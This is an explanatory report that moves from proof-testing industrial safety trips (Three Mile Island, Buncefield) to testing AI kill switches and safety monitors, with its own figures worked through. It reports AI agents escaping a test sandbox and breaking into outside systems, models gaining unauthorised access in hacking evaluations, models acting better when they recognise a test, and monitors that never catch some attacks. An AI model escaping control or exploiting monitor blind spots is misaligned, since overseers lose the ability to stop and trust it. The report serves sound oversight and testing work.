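1. **Record the as-found condition.** Staff write down the positions of the valves and bypass switches, the supply voltage and any alarms. Nobody cleans, adjusts or exercises anything first. One person stands at the operators' inlet valve throughout, ready to close it.
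2. **Close the valve against full flow.** With the tank half full and petrol arriving at 10 cubic metres a minute, a technician injects a "full" signal at the sensor's end of the cable. The trip passes if the flow meter reads zero within two minutes and the pressure in the pipeline stays below its limit.
3. **Let petrol reach the sensor.** Staff reset the trip, fill the tank to just below the sensor, and cut the flow to 1 cubic metre a minute. If the trip doesn't work, they now have about 40 minutes to close the inlet valve by hand instead of four. The trip passes if it stops the flow by itself within two minutes, and if the separate tank gauge shows that it acted within 2 centimetres of the set height.
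4. **Check for leaks.** The supplier's pump keeps pressure on the closed valve for ten minutes. The level may rise by no more than 1 millimetre, which is about 0.08 cubic metres. At that rate the remaining room would last for more than three days.
5. **Remove the power.** Staff lower the level, reset the trip and restart the flow, then switch off the supply to the logic unit. The valve must close without any signal from the sensor.
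6. **Record the as-left condition.** Staff restore the equipment, and a second person checks it against the list from the first step.

If the tank has two channels, staff repeat steps 2 to 5 for each one while the other is unable to act. The steps should be ordered so that the valve's first movement is against full flow. The valve has stood open since the last test or demand, so that movement is the best evidence of how it would respond to a real demand. Control Global recommends at least five full strokes during a test, but the later ones can't replace the first.

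A valve that sticks on the first attempt and closes on the second has failed the test, and the record should show a failure even though the valve now works. These records are also used to estimate the failure rate, *λ*. A plant that recorded only the as-left condition would calculate a failure rate of zero for a valve that stuck at every test. A guideline from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2008) covers how to classify such failures, update failure rates and then revise test intervals.

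## Tests that give false assurance or disable the system

At the end of the tank test, staff put everything back as it was. If they forget to reconnect the sensor cable, or leave open a bypass around the shut-off valve, the tank has less protection than it had before the test, even though the system passed.

### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

When the steam generators at Three Mile Island lost their normal water supply, all three emergency pumps were running at pressure within 30 seconds, according to the NRC chronology, but closed valves on both supply lines blocked the water. The steam generators dried out over the next few minutes. Operators opened the valves after eight minutes, and pressure in one steam generator began to recover 21 seconds later.

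The control room had indicator lights for these valves. Operators told the President's Commission that a maintenance tag had covered one of the lights, and nobody has explained why they didn't notice the other. The Commission also found that the plant had no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes, so one shift's mistake could easily pass to the next.

Shut valves blocked both emergency feedwater lines when the plant needed them. A regulatory test a few days earlier is a likely explanation, but the NRC's staff left the question open. Marsh states as fact that someone failed to reset an isolation valve after the test. The NRC evidently took that possibility seriously, because it told plants to make sure that valves went back to their correct positions after testing and maintenance. But Marsh describes one valve left shut after the test and another system out of service for maintenance,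 whereas the NRC recorded valves shut on both lines.

The blocked lines probably did less harm than the stuck relief valve, but they gave the operators another problem to solve in the same few minutes.

The NRC's remedies apply whatever the cause was. Its bulletin required plants with the same make of reactor to lock such valves in position or control them by equally positive means. Before taking a safety system out of service, staff had to inspect the redundant system to verify that it could work. They also had to verify the first system when it returned to service, and tell the operators about both the removal and the return. The inspection beforehand matters most for a plant with two lines, because closing one for a test leaves no protection if the other is already shut.

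The bulletin also gave a plant with only one full-capacity line 72 hours to restore the second before it had to start cooling down, and required a plant with neither to stop the chain reaction within an hour. These limits are useful only if someone knows that a line is blocked.

### The test lever at Buncefield

At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, a high-level trip similar to the one on the petrol tank failed on 11 December 2005. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011) by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator of Britain's major hazard sites. Tank 912 had been filling with petrol since the previous evening. At 3:05 a.m. its level gauge stuck, which disabled the three alarms that depended on it. The independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it did not respond. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5:37, and the vapour exploded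 shortly after 6:00. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people and engulfed over 20 tanks.

The tank had a floating lid that rose with the petrol. At the trip height it was supposed to lift a weight hanging from the switch, which would raise a magnet and operate an electrical contact. A lever on the switch let technicians raise the magnet by hand, and it had three positions:

| Lever | Effect on this tank |
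|---|---|
| Up | Simulates a full tank and sets off the trip |
| Horizontal | Normal service: the rising lid can operate the switch |
| Down | Disables the switch |

The down position existed because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, sold the same switch for detecting low levels, and technicians tested those installations by lowering the lever. It had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. After each test, the lever was either left down or left free to fall. The investigators did not say which had happened before the explosion, but either way the switch was disabled.

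The test could not reveal this fault, so a long run of passes was no evidence that the switch would respond to petrol. A technician tested the switch by raising the lever, which operated the contact even if the lever had been down for months. The trip worked, and the technician recorded a pass and then let go of the lever. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006, warns that such a switch may not work in normal use even though it "gives the appearance of functioning normally when tested".

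Recording the lever's position before anyone touched it would have exposed the problem at once, as would a test that first raised the petrol to the trip height. Carefully checking the lever after a lever test would also have been enough to restore the protection, provided the checker knew which position was correct. At Buncefield, none of the staff knew that the padlock was needed to hold the lever in place.

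HSE told sites with these switches to check immediately that the locking device was in place, and to use close supervision and manual measurement wherever they could not confirm that the switches worked. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The pin is the better remedy because it keeps the lever out of the dangerous position, while a padlock protects the tank only if every technician understands it and puts it back.

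The switch was the last defence if the gauge failed, and the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. The site came to depend more on the switch, which was often disabled. The control room screen also showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close all the tank's side valves. The button had never been connected, but several supervisors did not know this and the contractor never tested it. Even a crude functional test would have revealed the fault, so too much testing was not the only problem at Buncefield.

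### Preparation that hides faults

The person testing a device usually wants it to pass and often has grease within reach, so they may grease a stiff valve before timing how fast it closes. The test then measures a freshly greased valve and does not show whether the valve would have closed the day before.

NRC's *Maintenance* (1998), a guide for its inspectors, uses the term "preconditioning" for altering or adjusting the physical condition of equipment before a required test. The commission had already issued two notices on the subject. The first, issued in April 1996 and listed in NRC's *Information Notices*, was about circuit breakers, and the second was *Preconditioning of plant structures, systems, and components before ASME code inservice testing* (1997).

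Some of the violations described in the 1998 guide were written into the plants' own instructions. One procedure required technicians to inspect, clean and lubricate several breakers before the "as-found" test. Another required them to adjust the gas flow in hydrogen analysers before recording how accurate the analysers had been. At a third plant, staff greased the stems of four valves before measuring how quickly the valves moved.

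A flaw that was harder to spot occurred at a plant where a single hand switch opened valves in pairs. Staff turned the switch and timed valve A, closed both valves, then turned the switch again and timed valve B. Valve B had therefore always moved once before staff timed it, so the test would have missed a fault that made it stick only on its first movement. Timing both valves on the first movement, or alternating which one is timed first, would solve this.

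An NRC notice reports that a breaker at the Dresden plant in Illinois failed to open after a test run of a pump in June 1996, and that an examination found hardened grease inside. If staff had cleaned and lubricated the breaker beforehand, it would probably have opened, and they would have recorded a pass instead of discovering the fault.

Greasing repairs the valve and leaves it in much the same condition whether it is done before or after the test. But if it is done before, the test can't show that the plant had been unprotected, and the recorded failure rate will be too low. If a company has 100 tank trips with the usual *λ* of 0.014 a year and tests each of them yearly for ten years, it should find about 14 failures. If preparation corrects ten of these before the test, the company records four and calculates a *λ* of 0.004. Testing every five years would then appear to give a PFD of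 0.01, when the true value would be 0.035.

The NRC allows some preparation, mainly to protect people or equipment. One make of emergency diesel engine tends to collect water in its cylinders when idle, which could damage the engine when it starts. For a limited number of starts each year, staff may first turn the engine over with the cylinder drains open, but they must still make some starts in the as-found condition. They should also measure the water that drains out and judge whether the engine could have run with it. This is a good compromise because the preparation also produces evidence about the engine's condition.

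Inspectors have five questions to ask about any preparation, including whether the equipment would have failed without it and whether staff did the maintenance first only for scheduling convenience. Convenience is a common motive because, if staff service a valve before testing it, one test can count as both the check on their work and the routine test. The NRC requires a record of baseline performance in that case but notes that such a test does not show that the equipment can last from one routine test to the next. The sound order is to test, maintain, and test again, although this requires an extra test and each test carries its own risks.

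### The floor that frequent testing cannot lower

Testing can also do harm even when done correctly, because it wears the equipment, as probably happened at Salem, and takes protection out of service for a time. Mistakes can add to the harm, such as when a technician shuts down the plant by injecting a signal into the wrong terminal, or when someone fails to restore the protection afterwards.

Restoration errors are easy to add to the earlier formula. Let *p* be the probability that a test leaves the channel disabled until the next one. Then:

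PFD ≈ *λT*/2 + *p*

With *λ* = 0.014 a year and an illustrative *p* of 0.002, or one test in 500, the tank trip has these values:

| Time between tests | Faults that arise while waiting | Restoration errors | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0070 | 0.002 | 0.0090 |
| 3 months | 0.0018 | 0.002 | 0.0038 |
| 1 month | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.0026 |
| 1 week | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |

Testing monthly instead of yearly divides the first term by 12 but the total PFD by only about 3.5. The PFD cannot fall below 0.002 however often the plant tests, so the channel cannot reach safety integrity level 3, which requires a PFD below 0.001.

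The floor is the same in every row because more frequent testing causes more errors but shortens each one. With yearly tests, an error occurs about once in 500 years and disables the channel for a year. With monthly tests, an error occurs about once in 42 years and disables the channel for a month. In both cases, the channel is disabled 0.2% of the time.

Time out of service, by contrast, grows with the number of tests. Including the five hours per test assumed earlier, the total PFD is 0.0096 with yearly tests and 0.0094 with monthly ones, so monthly testing gains almost nothing. A constant *p* adds the same amount to the PFD at every test interval. The best interval therefore stays at about three and a half months, but the PFD there rises from 0.004 to 0.006.

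Shared errors limit the benefit of redundancy here too. If two channels each have a *p* of 0.002 and the errors are independent, the probability that both are disabled is 0.000004. If a tenth of the errors affect both channels, perhaps because one technician restores both on the same afternoon from the same wrong instruction, the probability is about 0.0002, which is 50 times higher. Having different people test the channels on different days helps, though it might not have at Buncefield, where everyone had the same misunderstanding.

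### Less testing or better restoration

These hazards are a weak reason to test less often. In the formula, *p* does not depend on *T*, so longer intervals do not reduce the share of time lost to restoration errors, and they leave ordinary faults hidden for longer.

Very poor restoration is an exception. If the tank trip went ten years without any test, its average PFD would be about 0.07. With yearly tests, it would be 0.007 + *p*, so testing does more harm than good if *p* is above about 0.063, or one test in 16. A site that often leaves its switch disabled, as Buncefield did, could well exceed that. Its switch might have been safer if nobody had touched the lever after installing it correctly. But using a pin to prevent the error would have made more sense than stopping the tests.

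Errors that later tests neither reveal nor correct are a stronger reason to test less often. Suppose a technician leaves a jumper wire across a contact that the routine test never exercises. The error stays until the ten-yearly overhaul, and each further test is another chance to make a similar error. With *p* still at 0.002, such errors add about 0.01 to the PFD with yearly tests and about 0.11 with monthly tests. Frequent testing is also worse if wear accumulates, because *λ* then rises with every operation.

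For other errors, the benefit of better restoration depends on how often the plant already tests. Suppose a second person catches nine errors in ten, which reduces *p* to 0.0002. If the plant tests yearly, this check lowers the PFD only from 0.009 to 0.0072. Testing monthly without the check would lower it to 0.0026, provided the tests took little time and caused little wear. If the plant already tests monthly, adding the check lowers the PFD from 0.0026 to 0.0008, a much larger reduction than weekly testing would give.

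The second person has to look at the equipment, not just sign the first person's form, and has to know what the correct position looks like. Equipment that resets itself after a test doesn't depend on either person. A spring can return a test lever to its normal position, and a test bypass can cancel itself after an hour. An alarm can also sound whenever a valve or lever is out of place. These devices can fail too, so a plant still needs to check them. For a plant that tests often, they are usually a better investment than more tests.

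A plant can estimate its own *p* only if staff record the position of every valve, lever and bypass before each test, and separately record any that the last test left in the wrong position. At Buncefield, the technician erased that evidence by moving the lever. With a restoration error, as with a greased valve or an AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test, the record shows a pass but the behaviour between tests remains unknown.

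## Testing whether an AI system can be stopped

A successful stop at the petrol tank means that petrol no longer flows in, but "stop" can mean several things for an AI system. A company may achieve one of them while the system keeps operating in another way.

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To use the model, staff load a copy of the weights onto specialised chips, where a program called an inference engine generates output on request, a process known as inference. An AI agent adds a second program that repeatedly requests the model's next step and carries it out, for instance by running a command or sending an email. Many machines can hold copies of the same weights, and each copy can serve many agents.

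### What "stop" can mean

| Kind of stop | What staff do | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End one session | Close one agent's task | Every other agent that uses the model |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the passwords and keys that give an agent access to other systems | The agent's computing, and access through any key that staff overlooked |
| Halt a class of jobs | End every run of one evaluation, or every job of one type | The same model in other kinds of job |
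| Stop all inference | Block every copy under the company's control from producing output | The agents' own programs, and copies held elsewhere |
| Lock the weights | Encrypt the stored file or restrict access to it | Copies already loaded on chips |

A full shutdown of a model requires both stopping all inference and locking the weights. Anyone with access to an unlocked weights file can load the model again, and locking the file doesn't stop copies that are already running.

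Some products combine the narrower stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

None of these stops reverses what an agent has already done. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article in Gulf News, gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to check whether it went through. The article also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that ending an agent's processes may not be enough. Staff may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models.

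### Many copies and many owners

Extra copies of a model make a full stop harder to achieve, because the stop has to reach all of them. Extra trip channels, by contrast, make a plant safer when any one of them can stop it. If each of *n* copies has an independent chance *q* of continuing to run after a stop order, the chance that at least one keeps running is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, that is about 10% for ten copies and 63% for 100. For a 99% chance of stopping all of 1,000 copies, *q* would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

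In practice, copies are unlikely to survive a shutdown independently of one another. If a list of machines leaves out a whole cluster (a group of computers managed together), every copy on that cluster survives. The chance of a complete stop may then be higher than the formula suggests, but a failed stop leaves many copies running instead of one.

The copies may also belong to different organisations. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that a stop can act at many levels, from chips to networks, and that someone other than the model's developer may control a given level. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Before ordering a stop, somebody has to find out where the trouble comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that mechanism.

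An AI developer has no switch for a copy of its system running on someone else's laptop. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

Cutting the electricity doesn't require a list of jobs, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that it is at best a weak backstop in the United States. Officials would have to locate the computers first, and could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. On-site backup power also kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. A meter at the grid connection can therefore read zero while a model is still running, so a test based on power use has to measure it at the machines.

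### OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with an unusually detailed account of how it shut the prototype down.

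| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 19 July | At 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after an alert, responders begin stopping active runs of the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation from running at all and sharply reduces network access for research jobs |
| By 23 July | Staff lock the weights, and all workloads of the model family are "reported shut down" |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the prototype and to models derived from it |
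| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more "low-traffic checkpoint" of the same family |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from a particular point in training. This one kept running for six days after the reported shutdown and nearly ten days after the first stops. OpenAI does not explain in the report how its staff missed the checkpoint or later found it. Perhaps it handled so few requests that it seldom appeared in the records they were checking, but that is a guess. OpenAI does not link the checkpoint to any further harm.

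A report that all workloads have stopped can cover only the workloads somebody has listed. It resembles the Three Mile Island lamp, which showed only the command sent to the valve. To verify the shutdown, staff would have needed a way to find copies without relying on that list. They evidently found the last checkpoint by some means, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that fact.

It is also unclear what remained to be stopped on 25 July if every workload in the family had stopped by 23 July. The later step may have covered derived models that the earlier one didn't, or the earlier report may have been wrong about more than one checkpoint.

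Outsiders had even less information. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. That may have been true, since the checkpoint shut down the next day could have been a different version. But a reader would reasonably have thought that the shutdown was complete.

The July shutdown counts as a failure even though every known copy eventually stopped, just as a valve that closes only on the second attempt counts as a failure. With one failure in one attempt, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% upwards at 95% confidence. But the attempt does show that a large AI company can be wrong about whether a model is still running.

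### Control Room

In the August report, OpenAI said it was building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. It was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if on-call staff did not respond to an alert. That is a sensible default, because an unanswered alert might then stop an evaluation unnecessarily, but would not leave one running that should be stopped.

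The main progress since then is a system that the company announced on 9 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects every research job that uses model output, including training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A job registers with Control Room and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run.
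2. The job attaches this ID to each request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system has Control Room mark the ID as stopped.
5. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The stop acts on the engine because researchers' own code is too varied. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI considers this code unsuitable for critical protections because many teams write it and change it often. The engines' code has fewer and more uniform paths.

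If Control Room itself fails, the engines deny all requests, just as the spring closes the tank's valve when the current fails. According to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the rule already covered research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something similar in hardware. Its chips, as Axios describes them, would not run without a valid authorisation.

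OpenAI's design is good, but it leaves three gaps that a test should examine. First, the job's own code keeps running after the stop. If a model has already written a script that copies files, the script could keep copying them after the engine stops producing output.

Control Room stops jobs, but in July OpenAI needed to stop a family of models. To do that, staff need a correct record of which jobs use which models. The check also protects only engines connected to Control Room. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system, which is the right precaution as long as the search doesn't start from Control Room's own list.

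OpenAI says a stop takes at most 35 seconds. The delay comes from caching, which lets an engine reuse a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's definition of the interval, which starts when Control Room "receives an instruction to stop a job". The 35 seconds therefore exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

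The decision can take much longer. In the August report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. In another statement, OpenAI said it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds begin, and eliminating them would shorten the whole response by only about 1%. Letting a monitoring system order the stop directly would save far more time but would also cause more false stops. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

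### A proposed stop test

The procedure below is a proposal adapted from the tank test, not an established standard. It assumes that the company runs its own models on several clusters.

1. Staff who don't operate the job scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, make their own list of running copies. They use network traffic, power readings at the machines and the contents of chip memory. They compare this list with the scheduler's, and record every mismatch before anyone corrects it.
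2. A test coordinator starts several harmless jobs, such as sorting lists of words, on different clusters. The jobs have the same kind of model, engine and permissions as real ones. Each job's own code sends a signal to a separate test computer every second and a different signal whenever it receives model output. One job requests output only once an hour, to imitate a low-traffic checkpoint.
3. Without warning, the coordinator asks the staff on call to stop all jobs of that type. The coordinator doesn't reveal that the jobs are harmless, but can cancel the exercise if a real emergency arises.
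4. The coordinator confirms the stop from the signals, the network traffic, the power use and the chip memory. A "terminated" label in the scheduler does not count.
5. The coordinator records when the request arrived, when somebody decided to act, when the command went out, when the last model output appeared and when the job's own code sent its last signal.
6. Staff try to restart each job under its old ID, under a new one and from the stored weights. They look again after 24 hours, because many schedulers restart failed jobs automatically.
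7. Staff restore normal service, and a second person checks that every legitimate job can run and that the stop mechanism is active again.

The test should cover each kind of stop separately, because a successful credential block could otherwise hide a broken engine check. For Control Room, testers should also switch the service off for an isolated group of engines to see whether those engines deny requests.

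Power and traffic measurements can miss an idle copy of a model, because a loaded model with nothing to do uses much less power than a busy one and may send almost nothing over the network. The proposal therefore includes a check of chip memory, where the weights remain until something removes them.

The two lists in the first step also give a rough estimate of how many copies are on neither. Suppose the scheduler lists 180 copies, the independent list has 150, and 135 appear on both. The scheduler lists 135 of the 150 copies on the independent list, or 90%. If it lists 90% of all copies, there are 180/0.9, or 200, in total. The two lists together contain 195, so about five copies are on neither. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that a copy missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. Low-traffic copies probably break that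 assumption, so the true number missing could well be higher than five.

Before the test, the company should set a time limit for the stop, based on how quickly harm could develop. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to extend their access from one Hugging Face machine to several of the company's clusters. A stop that took an hour would have prevented much of that if somebody had ordered it at the start. Other harms, such as a fraudulent payment, can happen in seconds. A company can't rely on a stop command to prevent those, so it has to limit what the agent may do.

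AI companies don't seem to have published the results of any drill like this, though some may have run drills privately. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not released independent measurements of Control Room's performance or disclosed how often it has stopped jobs. The 35-second figure is therefore the company's own. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions to settle before anyone orders a shutdown. Verification matters more now because the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to carry one out.

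OpenAI's real shutdowns could supply some of the missing evidence. The company paused training of its most capable models after another incident in September, and The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October. A pause could replace a scheduled test if OpenAI published independent measurements of what stopped and when, just as a well-recorded real demand could at the Runcorn site.

### Where the comparison with industrial plant weakens

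Software may change every week, whereas the tank's valve stays the same from year to year. Suppose a company releases an update weekly, and one update in 200 silently breaks the stop command. That is 0.26 failures a year, almost 19 times the rate assumed for the tank trip. The stop command would have a PFD of about 0.12 with yearly tests, which is inadequate, and about 0.011 with monthly tests. An automatic stop test after every update would find the fault within minutes and cost far less than emptying a tank. Unannounced drills could then be less frequent, since their main purpose is to test the staff and the list of copies.

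Past results are also less useful, because even a long run of passes with old versions of the software is weak evidence about the current one, and repeating a test on the same version under the same conditions will usually give the same result. Varying the jobs is more useful. If staff stop 300 randomly chosen jobs without a failure, the rule for clean records gives an upper bound of 1% on the share that would survive a shutdown. In a company with 10,000 jobs, that could still be 100 jobs, so sampling can't replace a complete list. OpenAI also advises organisations to assume that AI models may attack the systems that control them, a problem that doesn't arise with valves.

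A full test can also do more damage than closing a valve at the end of a delivery. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the business processes that depend on it could fail overnight. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds that it may be unclear whether the software's supplier or the customer's IT chief has the authority to stop a model built into business software. A company should settle this before a drill, or the staff on call may spend the available time looking for someone to approve the stop.

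Stopping a few harmless jobs is an AI company's equivalent of a partial-stroke test, and it doesn't show that a complete shutdown would work. Staff could test the complete shutdown on a separate copy of the service, or on one region at a time during planned maintenance. Research systems are even easier to test, because a false stop there wastes time and money but doesn't cut off a hospital or a bank. Control Room covers only research systems, and Raj reports that OpenAI has other tools for taking down the models that serve its customers.

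Smaller groups of jobs would make tests and real stops less disruptive. In the IT Brew article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT departments to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity. Staff could then revoke one identity and leave the rest working.

A narrow stop requires knowing which workloads run on which machines, and even the company that operates the machines can get this wrong. After one service outage, OpenAI added safeguards to stop a control cluster from managing the inference that serves customers, and began moving existing customer workloads to the cluster meant for them. If staff had shut down the first cluster before these changes, believing it handled only other work, they might have cut off customers.

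After the same outage, OpenAI also began work on a "circuit breaker" to prevent large unintended changes to its services. An emergency stop of all inference is also a very large change, so a circuit breaker without an exception for emergency stops could block or delay it. A test that halts only a few jobs would be too small to reveal this conflict.

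## Testing whether AI monitoring detects and raises the alarm

A command that can stop a job in 35 seconds only helps if someone decides to use it, and at an AI company that decision usually starts with an alert from a monitor. A company that reports "monitoring is on" is making five claims, any one of which can be false while the other four are true.

| Claim | A failure that looks normal | How to test it |
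|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the workload | Nobody connected this type of job to it | Compare the jobs that ran with the jobs the monitor read |
| The monitor is running | It has crashed, or it is reading empty logs | Sound an alarm when its regular signal stops |
| It recognises the behaviour | It reads the log and rates it harmless | Give it examples with known answers |
| The alert reaches someone | A mail server rejects the message | Trigger an alert and wait for a person to confirm it |
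| That person acts | The person decides that the alert is unimportant | Run an unannounced drill and time it |

Like the parts of one channel, all five claims must hold for the alarm to work, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the monitor covers 90% of workloads, runs 99% of the time and recognises 91% of harmful behaviour, 98% of its alerts arrive, and staff respond correctly to 90% of those. The chance that a harmful action leads to a correct response is then 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 72%. Perfect recognition would raise that only to 79%.

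### Which workloads the monitor reads

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" along with the actions. OpenAI had such monitors before July 2026, but according to its August report, they focused mainly on employees' use of coding agents and much less on research workloads, which included the hacking evaluation whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a perfectly accurate monitor can't raise an alarm about a job it doesn't read. OpenAI has since extended the monitors to training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

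Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar gap. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. Anthropic says the evaluations involved in the first three incidents it found ran without its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic later extended its offline monitoring, which checks logs after the event, to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

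A coverage gap can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers did not run on conversations with paid contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal tests apparently turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifier would have flagged. Anyone who looked for flags would have found none, the same result as if the classifier had been running and had nothing to flag.

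Coverage can also be partial by design. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an AI supervisor that monitors employees' coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, it checks at least 10% of code edits and commands. Each check covers the whole session so far, so the supervisor sees more than a tenth of what the agents do. If each action independently has a 10% chance of prompting a check, the chance that at least one of ten actions does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

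In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends monitoring coverage close to 100%. This is good advice, but it could lead to several times as many flags as the 10,000 or so the supervisor already produces each week.

To test a monitor's coverage, a company needs a list of jobs that does not come from the monitor. Anthropic learned this while investigating its own incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that an AI-driven search had picked out as possibly having internet access. The search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January.

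Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is a useful check, but the staff who designed the scan knew about these four incidents, and by the rule for clean records, finding four out of four is compatible with a scan that misses up to 53% of incidents.

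### Measured detection rates

Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for the supervisor on four sets of examples. The last column applies the rule for clean records, or its equivalent for sets with misses.

| Examples | Detected | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle attacks | 91% of 187 | 13% |
| Simple simulated attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | All 37 | 8% |
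| Simulated attacks from researchers linked to Apollo Research | 98% of 46 | 10% |
| Real sessions that staff edited to include an attack | All 5 | 45% |

The edited real sessions most resemble actual work, but there are only five. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the attacks in the UK institute's set, and attacks by a newer model might be harder to spot. Anthropic describes the exercise as an early pilot.

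The test also covered only the first stage of the process. A second model then removes common false alarms from the weekly 10,000 flags, software summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Some filtering is unavoidable, because spending five minutes on every flag would keep 21 people busy full time. But nobody tested the second model in the pilot. If it wrongly discarded one in five correctly flagged attacks, the detection rate on the synthetic sessions would fall from 91% to 73%. The second model needs its own test because it only removes flags, so it can never raise the detection rate.

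Axios describes a harder test, which it also attributes to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 risk report. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks, and it caught eight every time. The monitoring appendix of the February report doesn't include this test. The figures may come from a later version, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report after March. Axios is the only source found so far for these figures.

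Axios also reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. This is probably the share of attacks caught at least once in ten runs, because the rate for a single run must be lower. The eight attacks caught in all ten runs account for 80 catches, and another 12 were each caught between one and nine times, which adds 12 to 108. That makes 92 to 188 catches in 400 runs, or 23–47%. In ordinary use a monitor may read a session only once, so the single-run rate is the better guide to its performance.

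### What repeated runs can recover

If a monitor catches a particular attack with probability *q* on each run, the chance of catching it at least once in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. When *q* is zero, that chance is zero for any number of runs. The average detection rate doesn't show whether there are attacks the monitor never catches. The table compares two monitors that each catch an average of 35% of attacks per run. The first has a 35% chance of catching each attack. The second always catches eight of 40 attacks, catches 12 half the time and never catches the other 20.

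| Runs | Same chance for every attack | Half the attacks always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 43% |
| 5 | 88% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Running the second monitor ten times would still leave half the attacks undetected, though a company that knew only the 35% average might expect that to solve the problem. These missed attacks are the AI equivalent of the shared failures that β measures in redundant channels.

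Ten misses in a row do not prove that *q* is zero, however. Suppose that 32 of the 40 attacks each had a 4.6% chance of detection per run. Over ten runs, the monitor would be expected to miss 20 of them every time and catch the other 12 at least once, which is the pattern Axios reports. Over 100 runs, it would catch almost all of them at least once. Axios does not give the total number of catches, which would help to separate the two explanations. The total would be about 95 out of 400 if the 32 attacks were equally hard to detect, and about 140 if the monitor caught the 12 about half the time.

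Even in the favourable case, repeated runs would give staff far more false alerts to dismiss. If a harmless session has a 0.1% chance of a false flag on each run, independent of the others, it has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag in 100 runs.

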